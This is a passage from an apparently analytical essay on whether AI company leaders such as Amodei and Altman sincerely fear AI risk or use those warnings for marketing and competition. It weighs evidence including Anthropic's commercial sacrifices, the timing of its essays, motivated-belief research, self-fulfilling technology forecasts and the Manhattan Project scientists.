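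Amodei prefers to point to money and market position that Anthropic gave up. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised the company over its leaked draft bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Besides the delay of Mythos, they included biological filters so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

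Anthropic also refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that this would cost the company sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, when its annualised revenue was around $5 billion. Nvidia, by contrast, lobbied for permission to sell chips in China. Their different responses to the same large market support the belief explanation, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to refuse, since Chinese developers were copying its models' outputs.

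Calvin's own list supports the competition explanation. It includes Anthropic's in-house chip team, about $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the end of Anthropic's promise to pause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi judges that the decisions on Amodei's list required substantial sacrifices, though in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. The two lists are compatible because Anthropic has given up particular sales and some of its lead, but not its place at the frontier, which Amodei says his strategy requires.

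### The marketing charge

The most persuasive version of the marketing charge is that the labs profit from the fear, even if no one invented it, and that this explains how often and when the public hears about it.

In The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023), the computational linguist Emily Bender argued that warning that a product might eliminate humanity also advertises it, because such a product must be very powerful. Admitting a danger can also make a seller more believable. The Straits Times cites research going back to the 1940s that found people more persuasive when they acknowledged the weaknesses in their arguments, especially with educated or sceptical audiences.

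Critics also say that talk of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, such as biased medical software, and lets the labs look cooperative while they resist rules that would bind them now. Altman asked the Senate for regulation in May 2023. Within days he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its AI law was too strict, then said it had no plans to leave. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar imbalance in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which explained in far more detail how federal law would override state law than how anyone would measure dangerous capabilities or decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

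The newsletter Tech Trenches compares the dates of essays by Anthropic and Amodei with the dates of the company's business events. Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" came out three days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. Amodei's first essay on pacing came out ten days before a new model, and his second came out eleven days after the listing. The newsletter acknowledges that it can't prove the timing was deliberate.

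Coincidence could easily produce this pattern. If a lab had fifteen launches, filings and funding rounds scattered at random through the year, about 62% of days would fall within eleven days of at least one, and three unrelated essays would all do so about a quarter of the time. The newsletter's list for 2026 also counts the announcement of Mythos and the share prospectus as warnings, but these are themselves a launch and a financing event, so their timing is bound to match.

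### Warnings before there was anything to sell

Amodei was not working in technology in October 2013, when he discussed the danger of superintelligence in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about it. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI and was warning of an arms race between AI developers. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that labs form a coalition to prevent one. In a *New Yorker* account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. If Hedley remembers correctly, two colleagues under the same commercial pressure wanted to do quite different things.

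The other early warnings are weaker evidence. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had an AI company of his own, but he had already invested in DeepMind. Altman published his warning about superhuman AI in February 2015, three months before he proposed a new lab to Musk. Altman may already have been thinking about the lab, and fear of AI was what would interest Musk in backing it.

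Companies with plenty of AI to sell have mostly played down its dangers. According to *Genius Makers*, by the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about AI doom, because he didn't want lawmakers to think Facebook's AI would harm the world. He evidently thought such talk was bad for business.

The leaders who do warn about extinction also tend to tone it down for audiences with power over their companies. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* points out that when Altman listed his concerns to Congress in 2023, he left out extinction and spoke of issues such as privacy and disinformation. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If fear of extinction helped sell shares, we would expect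 the prospectus to emphasize it.

Most of the risk pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover ordinary business risks such as losing staff, even though the prospectus devotes a larger share of its length to risks than SpaceX's does. Anthropic used 93 of 335 pages (28%) and SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 (about 15%), according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

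The labs' positions on regulation don't fit a shared plan to shut out smaller rivals either. In 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic later supported safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and in June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much like aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would call even this a bid for dominance. Any support for regulation can look like self-interest to someone who already suspects it, so the disagreement among companies with similar interests is more informative.

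A reputation for caution may still be valuable to a company. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's listing, Max Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Nate Soares and others published a "MisAnthropic Statement". They accused Anthropic of exploiting its safety reputation for commercial and political gain, according to Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, an article hostile to both sides. The signatories fear superintelligence themselves, so they are unlikely to think Anthropic invented the danger.

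Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concludes from years of covering companies that Amodei and Clark aren't faking their worry about AI. The commentator Liron Shapira agrees that Anthropic's employees are sincere, but says their sincerity makes the company more harmful, because a worried company that builds AI anyway makes building it look acceptable.

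The leaders' sincerity also has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. If a tobacco company exaggerated the risks of a competitor's cigarettes for profit, the cigarettes would still be harmful.

### Beliefs that suit the job

Sincere people can still judge evidence in their own favour. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people read the same testimony about a motorcycle accident and negotiate a settlement. When they learned which side they were on before reading the testimony, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned afterwards. Knowing their side first apparently influenced how they read the evidence.

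The order in which the labs' leaders formed their beliefs therefore matters. Amodei feared AI before he had a stake in it, so his job can't have created that fear. But he founded Anthropic on the further belief that a careful company has to be at the frontier, and he has had a large financial interest in that belief since the company began. People who share his fear but don't own shares in a lab often reject that belief. *If Anyone Builds It*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, recounts that they told Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger models. Yudkowsky and Soares have built their careers on warning about AI, though, so they aren't disinterested either.

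Staff departures can produce the same pattern. When people who reject the case for building leave, the remaining staff agree with it more on average, even if none of them has changed their views. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and Coxon later left Anthropic. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he thought refusing could cost him $2 million in equity.

Tracking one person over time avoids this problem. Altman's view of the danger moved in the direction that was convenient for him. Shortly before the board removed him in November 2023, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. Amodei's estimate of the danger didn't fall between 2023 and September 2025, although Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $183 billion. Motivated belief is a better explanation for his confidence that Anthropic should keep building than for his opinion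 of the risk.

### Forecasts that help themselves come true

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that Moore's law was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip designers needed to know what factories could make in a few years, and equipment suppliers needed to know what chip makers would want. With Moore's law, both could plan for the same date. From the 1990s the industry also published roadmaps listing the problems engineers had to solve to stay on schedule.

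Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who study technological promises, describe how a promise can turn into a requirement. Someone predicts what a technology will do, others direct money and staff towards it, and soon a company that doesn't take part seems to be falling behind. An executive who privately doubts the prediction still has to respond to rivals who have acted on it. In such an industry, the belief and competition explanations overlap, because much of the competitive pressure comes from what rivals believe.

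A forecast can also speed up a technology without coming true. Suppose AGI is 20 years away at current spending, and each quadrupling of spending halves the time. If a forecast of five years persuades investors to spend four times as much, AGI would arrive in ten years, which is ten years sooner than it otherwise would have but five years later than predicted. The forecast would come true only if investors spent sixteen times as much.

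Attracting money doesn't guarantee progress either. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year "Fifth Generation" programme to build intelligent computers. It alarmed the American and British governments enough that they funded large programmes of their own, but it fell far short of its most ambitious goals.

There is fairly good evidence that warnings about AI helped create the companies now racing to build it. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reason to tease a critic, but his claim about DeepMind has support, since its founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped organise. Astral Codex Ten's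 *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* speculates that DeepMind hoped to gather the field's talent under cautious leaders so that nobody would need to race.

Fear also motivated the investors who led Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has given heavily to work on extinction risk, led the first, of $124 million, in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who was funding similar causes at the time, led the second, of $580 million. Those rounds amount to only about 0.5% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by June 2026, but they funded the company before it had a product that could attract ordinary investors.

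A commenter beneath Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* says the AI safety community created the race, which seems too strong. As evidence, the commenter says ChatGPT drew billions in investment from people who would otherwise have ignored AI, but those people were responding to a successful product. Google researchers also published the design behind today's language models in 2017 without needing warnings about AI to prompt them. Warnings probably affected who leads the field more than whether anyone would build such models.

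### The scientists who stayed

Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015, and the original project is a useful test of whether people keep building something after their reason for building it disappears. Many physicists joined it because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who arrived at Los Alamos with the British team in early 1944, thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using his own. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt, and he left in December. He is generally considered the only scientist to have left the project for reasons of conscience.

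In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat described why others stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how to use it. Work continued after Germany surrendered, ten weeks before the first test. The physicist Richard Feynman later reproached himself for not reconsidering his decision to join once his original reason had gone.

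The war with Japan was a real reason to continue, so the scientists who stayed on the Manhattan Project weren't necessarily deceiving themselves. Not all of them approved of how the bomb might be used. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition by Leo Szilard that urged President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first announcing terms and giving it the chance to surrender.

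The reason people give for joining a project may therefore be weak evidence of when they will leave it. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where some of the founders had come to fear China as well as Google by 2017. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, Google was trying to catch up, and a Google monopoly on AGI looked much less likely. OpenAI still took billions more from Microsoft and built faster. The motivated-belief explanation predicts that people will find a new reason to continue, but so does the belief explanation if the new danger is real.

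The AI labs' situation differs from the physicists' in important ways, though. Allied investigators captured German papers that showed how little progress Germany had made. Nobody has found such papers about rival AI developers, who release new models every few months, so the fear that drives the labs has not gone away. The physicists also worked for a government at war. Rotblat could only leave the project, which didn't delay the bomb, whereas Amodei or Altman can stop a training run. Unlike Rotblat, they also stand to lose a fortune if they stop building altogether.

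Lab employees' position is closer to Rotblat's, but they can speak more freely. When he left, he agreed not to discuss his reasons with colleagues, so few of them were prompted to ask themselves the same question. Coxon explained his resignation in public, and Hubinger publicly agreed with him.
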